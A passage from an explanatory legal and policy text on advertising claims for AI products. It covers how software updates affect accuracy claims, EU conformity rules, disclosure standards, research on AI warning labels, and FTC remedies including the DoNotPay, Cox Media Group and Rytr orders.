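If a test shows that an update has lowered performance below an advertised figure, the company has to stop making the claim. It has to change or withdraw the claim on its website, in app-store listings and in any commercial it is still paying for, because each new reader or viewer may buy the current version. It should also replace sales material it has given to resellers. It can't recall magazines that have already been printed, and an old press release in an archive is usually harmless if its date is obvious and the product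 page doesn't present it as current.

The fall must also be large enough to matter to buyers. A drop from 92 to 88 percent raises errors from 8 to 12 in every 100 tasks, an increase of half. Someone who checks every answer might not care, but a small business that relies on the assistant to send invoices probably would. A company that had advertised "more than 85 percent" could leave the page unchanged. Advertising a figure somewhat below the test result therefore saves work later and allows for chance in the original test.

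A performance claim that names the version tested, such as "92 percent in tests of the March 2026 model", stays literally true after an update, but it helps a buyer only if she can tell which version she will get. If the company now supplies a worse model, putting the March result at the top of its product page would still mislead most people.

People who already pay for the assistant may never look at the advertisement again. American law gives them less protection than new buyers, because deception usually concerns the claims that led to a purchase. But subscribers decide each month whether to stay. If a company knows the assistant has become seriously worse and keeps sending renewal notices that promise the old performance, it is making a new claim to them.

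### When an update makes a feature better

Updates that improve a product cause fewer legal problems, because an advertisement that promises too little rarely harms the buyer. But a later improvement doesn't make last year's exaggerated claim true.

An update can also raise an assistant's average success rate while making it worse for some users. Suppose 80 percent of requests are about email and 20 percent about tax. An update raises the success rate on email from 92 to 96 percent and lowers the rate on tax questions from 80 to 70 percent. Overall success rises from 89.6 to 90.8 percent, and the company could truthfully announce its most reliable version yet. But someone who bought the assistant for tax questions now gets 30 wrong answers in 100, up from 20. If the company shows tax questions in its advertising, it needs to retest them separately after the update.

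A claim such as "makes fewer errors than any other assistant" can become false when a competitor updates its product, even if the advertiser changes nothing. An advertiser that makes such a claim has to keep testing other companies' products, which change on schedules it doesn't control. A comparison that names the versions tested and gives the test date is easier to defend, but it is of little use to buyers once newer versions have replaced them.

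### European rules on conformity and updates

European buyers also have a protection that doesn't depend on deception. Two directives, which member states have applied since January 2022, require what a trader supplies to match both the contract and what a consumer can reasonably expect. This requirement is called conformity. Directive 2019/771 covers goods, including phones and other devices with built-in software, and Directive 2019/770 covers digital content and services, such as a subscription to an AI assistant.

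Advertising helps determine what a consumer can reasonably expect, even if the maker published it and a shop sold the product. The seller can avoid responsibility for a public statement if it did not know of the statement and could not reasonably have known, if someone had corrected the statement before the sale in the same or a comparable way, or if the statement could not have influenced the purchase. A small footnote would hardly correct a large heading in a comparable way, so the result would probably resemble NAD's view of "Available Now".

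Suppose a shop in Lyon sells a phone whose maker advertises an assistant that searches the owner's messages, but the feature is missing. Under this directive, the buyer can ask the shop to fix this free of charge within a reasonable time. If that doesn't happen, she can claim a price reduction or, unless the defect is minor, return the phone for a refund. A software update that adds the feature would count as a fix if it came soon enough, but a two-year wait would be difficult to defend for a phone. The buyer's practical difficulty is that the shop can't write the update and has to rely on the maker for it.

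Both directives also require traders to supply updates, including security updates, that keep the product in conformity. For a one-off purchase, the duty lasts as long as a consumer can reasonably expect, and for a subscription it lasts the whole term. A trader doesn't have to add new features that nobody promised.

Directive 2019/770 expressly covers updates that make a service worse. A trader may change a continuing service beyond what is needed to keep it in conformity with the contract only if the contract allows the change and gives a valid reason for it, the consumer pays nothing extra, and the trader explains the change clearly. If the change harms her use of the service in more than a minor way, the trader must notify her reasonably in advance, and she can usually cancel free of charge within 30 days. A subscriber whose assistant became noticeably worse at tax questions might therefore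 be able to cancel without proving that any advertisement had misled her. She would still have to show that the assistant had become worse, which is hard without the company's test results. The directive on goods has no matching right to cancel, so the owner of a phone would have to argue that the phone no longer conformed to the contract after the update.

### How long the updates last

A promise of future features is worth little if the maker stops updating the device first. In *Smart Device Makers' Failure to Provide Updates May Leave You Smarting* (2024), FTC staff checked whether the product pages of 184 connected devices, such as home cameras and smart appliances, said how long the maker would provide software updates. They found no such information for almost 89 percent of the products. The study measured what companies disclosed, not how long they supported the devices, so some of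 those products may have received updates for many years.

The staff warned that leaving out this information could break a federal law on written warranties, and that a company may deceive buyers if it misrepresents how long a product will remain usable. Advertising an AI speaker as "getting smarter over time" could raise this issue even if the ad gives no date. Reasonable buyers would expect improvements to continue for a good part of the speaker's life, and a maker that planned to end support after a year would have no basis for implying this.

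## Writing a disclosure that changes what buyers believe

Regulators judge a qualifying disclosure by its effect on what buyers believe. If buyers don't notice or understand it, they still believe the broader claim, and the advertisement is as deceptive as it would be without the disclosure.

### Clear and conspicuous

American regulators require a disclosure to be "clear and conspicuous". The FTC staff's guidance on digital advertising, *.com Disclosures* (2013), explains what this means in practice. The guidance is not binding, and following it does not guarantee that an advertisement is lawful, but lawyers still use much the same checks. Venable's *Advertising Law Tool Kit* (2026), for example, covers a disclosure's font size, wording and distance from the claim.

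If a company advertises an assistant that "answers your phone calls", but the assistant can handle only calls in English, the simplest solution is to write "answers your phone calls in English". FTC staff prefer advertisers to build the limit into the claim where possible, because anyone who reads the claim also reads the limit. A separate disclosure should be as close to the claim as possible, preferably on the same screen, including on a phone. In an example from the staff's guidance, a web page shows the price of a home camera in the middle column and the monthly fee in the left column. A person who zooms in on the price with a phone may never see the fee.

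The disclosure also has to be noticeable. It is more likely to work if it is at least as large as the claim, contrasts with the background and has no animation beside it. Advertisers should assume that people don't read whole pages. A spoken claim needs a spoken disclosure, since a listener may not be looking at the screen. The words have to be plain, so "en-US only" would not do. Buyers need the information before they add the product to their cart, and if other shops also sell the product, the disclosure has to be in the advertisement itself.

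A disclosure, like Tesla's warnings, can narrow a claim but cannot contradict it. Adding "in English" specifies which calls the assistant answers, but if the advertisement promised that the assistant would answer "every call", the company would have to change the promise itself.

These conditions rule out most of the places where technology companies put their caveats. FTC staff consider it highly unlikely that people read disclosures in terms of use, even if they click "I agree". The terms may still bind the user as a contract, but they don't change what she believed when she bought the product. Support pages also come too late, because people usually open them when something has already gone wrong. Even Apple's footnotes, which were on the same page as its "Available Now" heading, did not satisfy NAD.

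A link is acceptable for details too complicated to print beside the claim, as long as the buyer can see from the page that a limit exists and what kind it is. FTC staff approve of "Service plan required" next to a camera's price, with a link to the plan's prices. They reject a link labeled "Important Health Information" in an advertisement for a cooler marketed for keeping food cold on road trips. The link leads to a warning that the cooler may not stop bacteria from growing above 80°F, as in a hot car. The warning concerns the advertised use, so it belongs next to the claim. Companies can count how many people open a link. If only 3 percent do, the other 97 percent have seen the claim without the details, and the company should find another way to present them.

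A Canadian tribunal reached a similar result in the Air Canada chatbot case, finding the airline liable even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026, *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*).

### The Tiny Traveler baby monitor

NAD considered disclosures for an AI product in December 2025, in a joint inquiry with the advertising industry's children's unit. Horizon Brands sells the Tiny Traveler Ai Classic, a baby monitor with an AI chip in its camera. The company advertised that the monitor detects laughing and crying and alerts parents when a baby stands or moves. NAD accepted the description "AI-powered" based on documents about the chip and product inspection reports. Those documents show that the product contains AI, but parents mainly want to know whether it detects crying.

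According to BBB National Programs (2025), Horizon's tests found an accuracy of about 89 percent for laughing, 78 percent for crying and 90 percent for "Virtual Fence" movement alerts. NAD thought the laughing and crying tests were too limited to support the claims. Kelley Drye's *NAD Examines AI Claims* reports that NAD mentioned a "limited sample size" and seemed concerned that it had not seen the method behind the movement tests. A small sample leaves the true accuracy uncertain. If Horizon had tested 50 cries and the monitor had caught 39, the accuracy would be 78 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 65 to 87 percent. Without the method, a reviewer can't tell whether the test rooms resembled ordinary bedrooms.

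The monitor could also detect laughing and crying only if the camera was a certain distance from the baby and the baby was in the frame. These limits are material because parents can easily run into them, for example by putting the camera across the room. They are also hard to guess, because people usually hear a baby cry and may not realize that the monitor has to see the baby's face. Horizon offered to explain the limits in a disclosure. NAD thought this would help but would not be enough, and recommended that the company disclose them clearly and conspicuously. Kelley Drye infers that NAD probably wanted the limits in the claim itself or closer to it. If the true distance were six feet, for example, the claim could be "Detects crying when your baby is in view and within six feet."

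No disclosure could have fixed Horizon's safety claims, because a note that the monitor may miss cries would have contradicted them. The company had advertised that the monitor could "ensure" a baby's safety, so that parents could "rest easy". NAD concluded that parents could take this as an assurance of safety, although the monitor only gives them information to act on, and recommended that Horizon drop the language. A parent who rests easy stops listening for the baby. If the monitor catches 78 percent of crying spells and its misses are independent, it has about a 53 percent chance of missing at least one of three spells in a night (1 − 0.78³).

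Horizon agreed to follow the recommendations. When the evidence is good enough, NAD does accept claims about AI that interprets crying. In March 2026, it found that Dorel, which sells smart bassinets, had supported its express claims about a feature called CryAssist (BBB National Programs, 2026).

### "AI can make mistakes"

Makers of general-purpose assistants mostly rely on one short notice. ChatGPT and Gemini, for example, show a line such as "AI can make mistakes" in the chat window (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, 2026).

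This notice does little to qualify an advertisement. It is equally true of an assistant that gets one answer in a thousand wrong and of one that gets four in ten wrong, so buyers can't use it to tell the two apart. It also names no task, so a user whose assistant writes good emails can't learn from it that the assistant's tax answers are much worse. And because the notice is in the product, many buyers first see it after they have paid. That matters less for an assistant with a free version, since people who upgrade after months of use have seen the notice many times, but they still don't know how often the assistant fails or at which tasks.

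A company accused of promising an assistant that never errs can argue that no reasonable buyer expects perfection, because everyone knows assistants make mistakes. That is a good defense against that charge, but a much weaker one when the advertisement makes a more specific claim. Everyone knows that cars break down, but that doesn't excuse a dealer who advertises a car that "starts every morning" when it fails one morning in five. Likewise, people who know that assistants err may expect two wrong answers in a hundred when the true number is thirty. The defense also undermines the company's own notice that its assistant can make mistakes, because a statement that only repeats what buyers already believe cannot narrow a claim.

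### Experiments on notices and stated uncertainty

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested the standard wording on 186 medical students. Each student diagnosed three ambiguous cases and then read an argument, attributed to ChatGPT, for the other possible diagnosis. The students changed their diagnosis 15.9 percent of the time with a prominent warning and 15.3 percent without one.

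Kıyak and colleagues suggest that the students already trusted ChatGPT so little that a warning could hardly reduce their trust. This fits the argument that people already know, though medical students judging a diagnosis are better informed than most buyers of an assistant. The result is imprecise. The 95 percent confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.46 to 2.59, so the true rate with the warning could be roughly 8 to 32 percent. Because both diagnoses were plausible in every case, the trial could not measure whether the warning helped students reject bad advice.

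Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, did measure this. Their 400 participants answered two difficult logic questions from a law-school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They then received advice from a language model and answered again. For one group, each piece of advice ended with a reminder to verify it because the model might not know the full context. The logic advice was wrong half the time. Among people whose first answer differed from the advice, the results on the logic questions were:

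| | Without the reminder | With the reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Followed correct advice | 66% | 71% |
| Followed wrong advice | 56% | 44% |
| Ratio of the two rates | 1.17 | 1.62 |

The higher ratio means that people with the reminder were better at telling good advice from bad (p = 0.04). This is the best experimental support for a notice, but it is weak. The reminder had no reliable effect on the ratio for the bean estimates, and the groups' final accuracy did not differ reliably on either task. Bo and colleagues also tested two other interventions and measured reliance on the estimates in three ways, making twelve comparisons of this ratio, so one result at p = 0.04 could easily be luck. The reminder was also more useful than the standard notice, since it came with every answer and asked people to do something. Its effect might fade outside the laboratory, where advice is right far more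 often and users can learn to ignore a warning that rarely applies.

More detailed warnings can change beliefs. Zhou and colleagues showed one group of American adults only the standard notice, while four other groups first read cards about particular risks, each with an example conversation. Average trust in assistants for health information was 3.13 on a five-point scale with the notice alone and 2.73 with the cards. The gap was a little under half the typical spread between individuals' answers (d = 0.45). Cards about health risks reduced trust more than general ones (d = 0.26).

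These results suggest that users don't already know enough, since the cards should otherwise have had little effect. Among people who saw only the standard notice, those who understood the technology least also trusted it most. But the 500 participants only reported their attitudes, and some may have reported less trust because they had just spent several minutes rating risks. The cards also didn't make people more confident about when to use an assistant, and no advertiser could expect buyers to study a set of them.

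People can trust an assistant less and still be influenced by it. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people talked to a chatbot about a real personal conflict. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to take the user's side. A banner warning that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong" slightly reduced people's moral trust in it (d = 0.18). The banner had no reliable effect on how right they thought they had been (d = 0.08) or on their willingness to repair the relationship. The study was large enough to rule out more than a small effect on these outcomes. However, it tested flattery, which may be harder to discount than a wrong date or price.

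A company could also state how uncertain each answer is. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with AI answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw an uncertainty score for the whole answer, another saw a score for each reasoning step, a third saw a score for each word, and a fourth saw no scores. People who saw word-by-word scores agreed with the AI more often, and those who saw scores for each step did less checking elsewhere. No version reliably improved accuracy. The scores came from the model itself, and Villavicencio and colleagues note that models are often overconfident even when they are wrong. The study is therefore weak evidence about disclosing a failure rate that a company has measured in tests.

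In their review of such research, Blanchard and colleagues conclude that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail look more promising. In one study they reviewed, such descriptions helped people catch errors in three kinds of task. Blanchard and colleagues also warn that a company's marketing can suppress the skepticism its disclaimer is supposed to create.

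All of these experiments tested people who were using or evaluating an assistant, not people deciding whether to buy one after seeing an advertisement. A company could test an advertising disclosure with a controlled survey that shows one group the advertisement with the disclosure and another group the advertisement without it, then asks both how many of the assistant's answers in a hundred they expect to be right. If the true number is 70 and both groups say 95, the disclosure has failed, even if it was printed in large type.

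### Three ways to rewrite a broad claim

Suppose a company advertises that its assistant "understands any document". It could name a narrower task, state the conditions, or publish a test result:

| New claim | Cost to the advertiser | Benefit to the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| "Finds the rent, deposit and notice period in a home lease" | People with other documents may lose interest | She knows which job the company is promising |
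| "Understands typed English documents of up to 50 pages" | It admits limits that a rival may leave out, and must update them | She can check before paying whether her documents qualify |
| "Found the correct notice period in 372 of 400 US home leases (version 4.1, tested October 2026)" | It must pay for tests, repeat them after updates and publish a 7 percent failure rate | She can decide whether to check the answer herself |

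The first version greatly reduces the evidence the company needs, but "finds" still implies that the assistant is usually right about ordinary leases, and a renter can't tell whether that means 80 or 99 percent of the time.

The second version is probably the easiest to write, since engineers already know the limits on length and format. But it is less of an improvement than it seems, because a physics paper and a divorce settlement can both be typed English documents of under 50 pages, and the company still needs evidence for a very wide range of tasks.

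A buyer learns most from the third version, although it covers only one question about one kind of document. If a qualified person needs ten minutes to check each lease, the test takes about 67 hours. That is practical for one kind of document, but testing thirty kinds the same way would take about 2,000 hours. The company also risks losing customers to a rival that still claims to understand "any document" and publishes no failures, unless regulators pursue that claim.

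The company can combine all three approaches in about twenty words: "Finds the notice period in typed US home leases. Correct in 372 of 400 tests of version 4.1, October 2026." This disclosure fits directly under a headline, and its parts don't contradict each other.

### Choosing which limits to state

A baby monitor has a handful of important limits, but a general-purpose assistant has far more than an advertisement can list. It may misread handwriting, confuse two people with the same name, miss an exception in a contract or use last year's tax rates. FTC staff warn that extra material can make the main message harder to take in and that people ignore disclosures they see too often, so someone has to choose which limits to disclose.

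The company is the first to choose which limits to disclose, since it writes the advertisement and has the test results and complaints. It has a reason to choose harmless ones. "May not read handwriting" sounds candid and probably loses few sales. Suppose handwriting causes an AI assistant to fail on 5 of every 100 documents, but the user sees an error message and loses only a minute. Suppose the assistant also gives the wrong notice period for 1 lease in 200, and the renter doesn't notice and pays an extra month's rent of $1,500. The second failure is a tenth as common, but it costs an average of $7.50 for every lease the assistant reads. A reviewer should therefore ask how often a failure occurs, how much harm it does and whether the user is likely to notice it in time.

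What a company should disclose also depends on the tasks shown in the advertisement. If a commercial shows a renter asking when she can move out, the company should disclose the problem with notice periods even if few users ever ask about leases. The FTC's draft policy on AI accuracy would require companies to disclose more in the same limited space. According to the law firm Reed Smith, they would have to repeatedly and conspicuously disclose any aims that users don't expect.

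A company can't disclose every limit when an advertisement first runs, because users will try things that no tester thought of. Once complaints reveal a serious problem with an advertised task, the company has to change the advertisement. A notice sent only to existing customers may protect them from further harm, but it does not qualify the claim that new buyers see.

The company can put part of the list behind a link. It could write "Accuracy varies by type of document" beside the claim and link to its results for leases, insurance policies and medical bills. This follows the FTC's approach to the camera's service plan, since buyers can see that the limit exists without opening the link. This disclosure would not be enough if the assistant were wrong about a third of insurance policies and the advertisement showed someone asking about a policy.

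If the material limits don't fit beside a claim, the FTC advises changing the claim or not running the advertisement. A company that claims its product "understands any document" could not list every exception, so it should instead name the few kinds of document it has tested.

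## Choosing a remedy after a claim has misled

When a company withdraws a misleading advertisement, people who saw it may go on believing it, and its customers have already paid. A regulator or court therefore has to decide whether ending the claim is enough. The main remedies in the United States run roughly from mild to severe:

| Remedy | What it needs in law | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stop or change the claim | Proof of deception, or the company's consent | Tesla's renaming of its driving software |
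| Hold evidence for future claims | The same, plus a reasonable link between the order's terms and the deception | DoNotPay |
| Notify past buyers | Consent, or a court order to redress their injury | DoNotPay's email to subscribers |
| Correct the belief in public | Proof that the advertising helped create a false belief that will outlast it | Listerine mouthwash, Doan's pills |
| Refund buyers | Consent, breach of an FTC rule, or a final FTC order followed by a lawsuit | Cox Media Group |
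| Pay a penalty | Usually breach of an earlier order or of a rule | Up to $53,088 per violation of an order |
| Stop offering the product | A reasonable link to the violation, and in practice usually consent | Rytr, until December 2025 |

The ranking is rough, because a small refund can cost a company less than a year of corrective advertising. Regulators often combine several remedies.

Deception is already illegal, but an order barring a company from repeating a false claim makes the next violation expensive. According to the FTC, each violation of a final order can cost up to $53,088. Companies must also already have evidence for their claims, and an order that repeats this duty adds a written standard and a penalty for failing to meet it.

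The FTC can also seek penalties from a company that knowingly repeats a practice the agency has condemned in a case against someone else. The earlier case must have ended in a litigated order, and most of the AI cases have ended in settlements, which the agency can't use to seek penalties from a competitor who makes the same claim.

### Refunds after *AMG Capital*

For decades the FTC recovered buyers' money by going straight to federal court under Section 13(b), which lets it ask for a permanent injunction. This was its primary way of getting money for first-time violations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021). The Supreme Court unanimously ended the practice in *AMG Capital Management, LLC v. Federal Trade Commission* (2021), reversing an order that Scott Tucker, who ran a payday-lending business, pay $1.27 billion. The Court reasoned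 that an injunction controls future conduct, whereas a refund makes up for past conduct. Congress had also passed Section 19, which attaches conditions to refunds, two years after Section 13(b). It would have had little reason to set those conditions if the FTC could already get refunds without them.

Section 19 gives the FTC two ways to seek refunds. If a company has broken one of the agency's specific rules, the FTC can sue directly. It did so against sellers of AI-run online shops, who allegedly broke its Business Opportunity Rule. No such rule covers claims about how accurate or capable an AI product is. For those claims, the FTC must first obtain a final order in its own administrative process, then sue and show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. This is harder to prove than deception, for which honest belief is no defense. A company that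 sincerely overestimated its assistant may therefore have deceived its customers and still owe them no refund under Section 19.

The administrative route has since become less reliable. The FTC had ordered Intuit, the maker of the tax software TurboTax, not to advertise products as free unless it met detailed conditions. In *Intuit, Incorporated v. Federal Trade Commission* (Jones, 2026), the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit threw out that 20-year order. Judge Edith Jones reasoned that deceptive-advertising claims closely resemble old common-law actions for fraud and deceit, so under the Constitution only a court may decide them. The Department of Justice (2026) told Congress in June that it would not ask the Supreme Court to review the decision. It noted that the FTC can still bring such claims in federal court.

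The decision binds courts only in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, but any national advertiser could use it, because the FTC Act lets a company challenge an order wherever it does business. Intuit, which is based in California, chose the Fifth Circuit. Cooley's *Fifth Circuit Holds FTC Adjudication of Deceptive Advertising Claims Is Unconstitutional* (2026) links the ruling to the agency's ability to obtain money. If the FTC sues in court, it can get an injunction but no refund. If it issues an order through its own process instead, a national advertiser can have that order overturned before the refund lawsuit begins. A company that refuses to settle can therefore probably avoid paying refunds to the FTC for an exaggerated accuracy claim that breaks no specific rule.

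Consent orders seem safe, because Jones distinguished earlier cases in which the parties had agreed to an agency's decision. But a company negotiating a settlement now knows how little the FTC could win if the talks failed. State attorneys general and private plaintiffs can still seek money under state law, as the iPhone buyers did in the case Apple settled for $250 million.

Refunds alone would not deter many companies. Suppose a false claim brings in $2 million of extra profit, and regulators catch one such claim in five. If each company caught repaid the full $2 million, offenders would still keep an average of $1.6 million. Regulators would have to collect $10 million from each company caught to remove the average gain, and American law rarely allows that for a first offense.

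### Corrective advertising for Listerine and Doan's

Corrective advertising requires a company to tell the public, in later advertisements, that an earlier claim was false or unsupported, so as to correct the belief the claim created. Two decisions of the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., set out when the FTC may order this.

The first concerned Listerine, a mouthwash that Warner-Lambert had advertised to consumers since 1921 as helping with colds and sore throats. The FTC concluded that it did not. The liquid never reached the parts of the body where cold viruses act, and a study of schoolchildren that seemed to show a benefit had used no placebo for its first two years. In 1975 the agency ordered the company to stop making the claim and add a correction to its next $10 million of Listerine advertising, about a year's budget, according to Time's *Corrective ads for Listerine*.

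Warner-Lambert, the maker of Listerine, argued that the FTC Act mentions only orders to "cease and desist", so the agency could stop a claim but not compel a new statement. Judge J. Skelly Wright rejected this argument in *Warner-Lambert Company v. Federal Trade Commission* (Wright, 1977). Courts had long let the FTC require sellers to disclose unfavorable facts. For example, the makers of Geritol, an iron supplement, had to tell buyers that most tired people do not lack iron. Wright reasoned that without a correction, people would keep buying Listerine because of what they had learned from decades of advertising.

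Under the test the court approved, the FTC may order a correction if the advertising played a substantial role in creating or reinforcing a false and material belief about the product, and if that belief would linger after the advertising stopped. The court upheld the sentence "Listerine will not help prevent colds or sore throats or lessen their severity", but it removed the FTC's opening words, "Contrary to prior advertising". It thought the correction would be noticeable enough without them, and that they might serve mainly to humiliate the company.

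The FTC did not order corrective advertising in another litigated case for nearly 25 years, according to Pharmaceutical Online's *D.C. Circuit upholds FTC's corrective advertising order*. The next case concerned Doan's, a back-pain pill. In 1987 its new owner, Ciba-Geigy, found in a marketing study that Doan's had a weak image among consumers compared with leading painkillers. From 1988 to 1996 the company advertised that Doan's was made for back pain and had an ingredient that its rivals lacked. Both statements were literally true, but together they implied that Doan's worked better, and the company had no evidence for that.

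The FTC's case for a correction rested mainly on two surveys, one from before the campaign and one from six months after. The agency's expert, the marketing professor Michael Mazis, found that belief that Doan's was more effective had risen by 0.5 to 1.25 points on a seven-point scale, relative to three rival brands. Belief that it was safe, which the company had not advertised, had fallen about as much as it had for the rivals. The safety result is a useful check because a general improvement in the brand's image should have raised both beliefs. In the later survey, 77 percent of Doan's users and 45 percent of people who knew of the brand but did not use it thought it was better than other brands for back pain.

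The 77 percent figure is weak evidence by itself, since people tend to think well of the painkiller they have chosen. The 45 percent figure and the change since 1987 are more convincing, though Mazis had to compare two surveys that different researchers designed for different purposes. The court nevertheless upheld the order in *Novartis Corporation v. Federal Trade Commission* (Henderson, 2000). Novartis, which by then owned the brand, had to state for at least a year that Doan's relieves pain but that no evidence shows it to work better on back pain than rival painkillers. It also had to spend about $8 million, the disputed campaign's average annual budget, on advertisements carrying the statement. Broadcast commercials of 15 seconds or less were exempt because the correction would have left too little room for the company's own message.

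One FTC commissioner, Orson Swindle, objected to the correction in his *Statement of Commissioner Orson Swindle* (1999). He argued that the evidence did not show the false belief would last until July 2000, and that forcing a company to correct a belief people may no longer hold violates the First Amendment. He had a point about the evidence, because a survey taken six months after a campaign cannot show what people will believe four years after it. The court said it only had to decide whether the FTC's inference was reasonable. Beliefs that last six months without advertising often last longer, especially when people cannot easily find out that they are wrong.

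To use this remedy against the maker of an AI assistant, the FTC would need similar surveys, and the company's own market research could supply some of them. The first question might be hard to answer, since people also learn about AI from news reports, friends and rival companies. The answer to the second depends on the claim. If a company falsely advertises that its assistant can answer phone calls, users will find out within days. If it falsely advertises that the assistant's medical answers are as good as a doctor's, users may never find out, so a public correction is far more useful for the medical claim.

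### How much the Listerine correction changed

Warner-Lambert ran its Listerine correction for 16 months between 1978 and 1980, as a five-second statement in the middle of 30-second television ads. *Misinformation and Its Correction* (Stephan Lewandowsky, Ullrich Ecker and colleagues, 2012) reviews the results. Telephone surveys during the campaign found that the belief that Listerine relieves colds had fallen significantly. However, 42 percent of Listerine users still thought the company was promoting it as an effective cold remedy. Fifty-seven percent said its supposed medical effects were a key reason for buying it, compared with 15 percent of users of a competing mouthwash.

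These numbers probably overstate how many people in the whole population still believed the claim. People who had bought Listerine for colds could have stopped buying it once they accepted the correction, which would have removed them from the user figures. The 42 percent also measures what people thought the advertising claimed, not whether they believed it. But the gap between 57 and 15 percent is large, and it concerns people's stated reason for buying. Sixteen months of short corrections had clearly not undone more than fifty years of consumer advertising.

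Both orders set how much the company had to spend on the correction but not how many people had to understand it. A company that has to spend $10 million has no reason to make the correction memorable. An order could instead run until a survey shows that belief in the false claim has fallen to an agreed level. The company would then want the correction to be clear, because that would end its obligation sooner. But people might go on believing the claim for reasons the company can't control, so the order would still need a final date.

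### The DoNotPay order

The FTC's AI settlements have so far relied on milder remedies. DoNotPay had promoted its subscription service as "the world's first robot lawyer". According to the FTC, the company never tested whether the service's legal documents and advice matched a human lawyer's work, and it hired no lawyers to check their quality. DoNotPay could have run a simple test by giving the same small disputes to its software and to several lawyers, then asking other lawyers to grade the documents without knowing who or what had written them.

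Under the FTC's *Decision and Order* of January 2025, DoNotPay paid $193,000, which the agency may use for refunds. The company can't claim that a product works like a human lawyer unless it has reliable evidence, defined much as in the order against Evolv over its weapons scanners. The same condition applies to claims about other professional services, such as accounting, translation and medical advice. The order lasts 20 years. For five years after the company last makes a claim that the order covers, it must keep any test result or complaint that casts doubt on the claim.

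DoNotPay also had to email everyone who newly subscribed between 2021 and 2023. The email text attached to the order doesn't mention any limitations of the service's law-related features, although the FTC describes the email as a warning about them. It tells customers that the FTC "claims" some of the advertising was false and unsupported, that DoNotPay neither admits nor denies this, and that the company has stopped making the claims. A customer who used the service to write a demand letter in 2022 can't tell from the email whether the letter is likely to contain a mistake or whether to show it to a lawyer.

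Nobody had tested the service, so the FTC had no failure rate to report, but the email could have included that fact and advised customers to have someone check any document they were still relying on. As written, it mentions a legal settlement and leaves customers to work out what it means for them.

### The Cox Media Group orders

Cox Media Group and its two smaller partners, MindSift and 1010 Digital Works, settled for $930,000 over "Active Listening", their supposed eavesdropping service. According to the FTC, Cox pays $880,000 and the partners $25,000 each, and the money goes toward refunds for Cox's customers. The settlement also bars the companies from misrepresenting the features of their advertising services, how well those services target an area, their use of voice data, or whether people have consented to that use.

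The consent claim was a separate deception. The companies had told customers that people "opted in" by accepting various apps' terms of service. The FTC rejected this and added that if the service had worked as advertised, collecting voices without proper consent would itself have been illegal. So the companies could not have remedied the deception by building the product later, as a phone maker can by delivering a late feature.

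The final orders last 20 years, according to PPC Land's *Cox Media Group faces 20 years of FTC oversight* (2026). If the government sues over a violation, the 20 years generally start again. The companies must also keep records that tend to show they have broken the orders. PPC Land describes no duty to correct the claim in public. Many people suspect that their phones listen to them, and publicity about "Active Listening" may have strengthened that suspicion. But the FTC would have struggled to meet the Listerine test, because the companies had aimed their sales material at other businesses and the suspicion is much older than the service.

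### Why the FTC set aside the Rytr ban

Rytr's order went further than either of these because it took away a product feature. Rytr agreed not to offer any service for generating reviews, which its AI tool had done. The FTC's 2024 complaint alleged that the feature's "likely only use" was to produce fake reviews, and that some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of them, according to Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr order for burdening AI innovation*. On 22 December 2025 the agency, under new leadership, set the order aside. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* reports that this was the first time the FTC had acted on the AI Action Plan's instruction to review old orders.

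In its *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the FTC concluded that the complaint described no violation and did not even allege that anyone had published a false review written with Rytr's tool. A real customer could also use the tool honestly, by asking it for a first draft and then editing it. Ferguson had argued in his 2024 dissent that the theory against Rytr would equally condemn makers of pencils, printers and word processors. He warned that it risked "strangling a potentially revolutionary technology in its cradle".

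The argument for restraint is strong when the remedy is a complete ban. A ban also takes the tool away from honest users, and it may discourage developers from building other useful products that someone could misuse. The FTC can also pursue the people who post fake reviews. Under a rule in effect since October 2024, it can seek penalties from those who knowingly write, buy or sell fake reviews, including AI-generated ones.

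The argument for keeping some kind of order is that the harm is hard to trace. A shopper who buys a bad blender because of fifty invented reviews will probably never learn they were fake, let alone which tool produced them. If a regulator has to find a published fake and link it to the tool before acting, it will miss most of the harm. The volume of reviews was also suspicious, because nobody can have tried ten thousand products. A marketing agency might have innocent reasons for producing many drafts, but Rytr could at least have asked what the drafts were for.

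The FTC did not estimate how much the order cost Rytr or anyone else. It reasoned that an order has no benefit if there was no violation, so any burden is undue. That reasoning is sound if the complaint was defective, but it offers little guidance when the violation is real and the remedy is expensive. The FTC also did not discuss a narrower order, such as a cap on how many reviews one account can generate, which would have hindered mass production while still letting an honest customer draft one review.

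The decision has little bearing on companies that exaggerate what their own products can do. The FTC wrote that it would continue to hold such companies accountable and cited the DoNotPay case as an example.

### When the product changes after the order

Listerine's formula had not changed since 1879, so its correction stayed accurate throughout the campaign. The case took about six years from the FTC's complaint to the Supreme Court's refusal to hear it, and in six years the maker of an AI assistant may replace its model many times. If the FTC ordered a company to state that its assistant "does not reliably check leases", and an update then made the assistant reliable, the correction would mislead new buyers. The government would also have trouble justifying it under the First Amendment, because it would no longer prevent any deception.

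If an update makes the advertised claim true, the company can ask the FTC to change the order because the facts have changed. The agency has 120 days to decide, and the company may have released another version by then. The FTC could avoid this problem by stating in the order when the correction can end. The company could then stop correcting the claim for new buyers once it showed, in a test the order describes, that the current version does what the old advertisement promised. It should still have to notify past buyers, because an update doesn't help a renter whose lease the old version misread.

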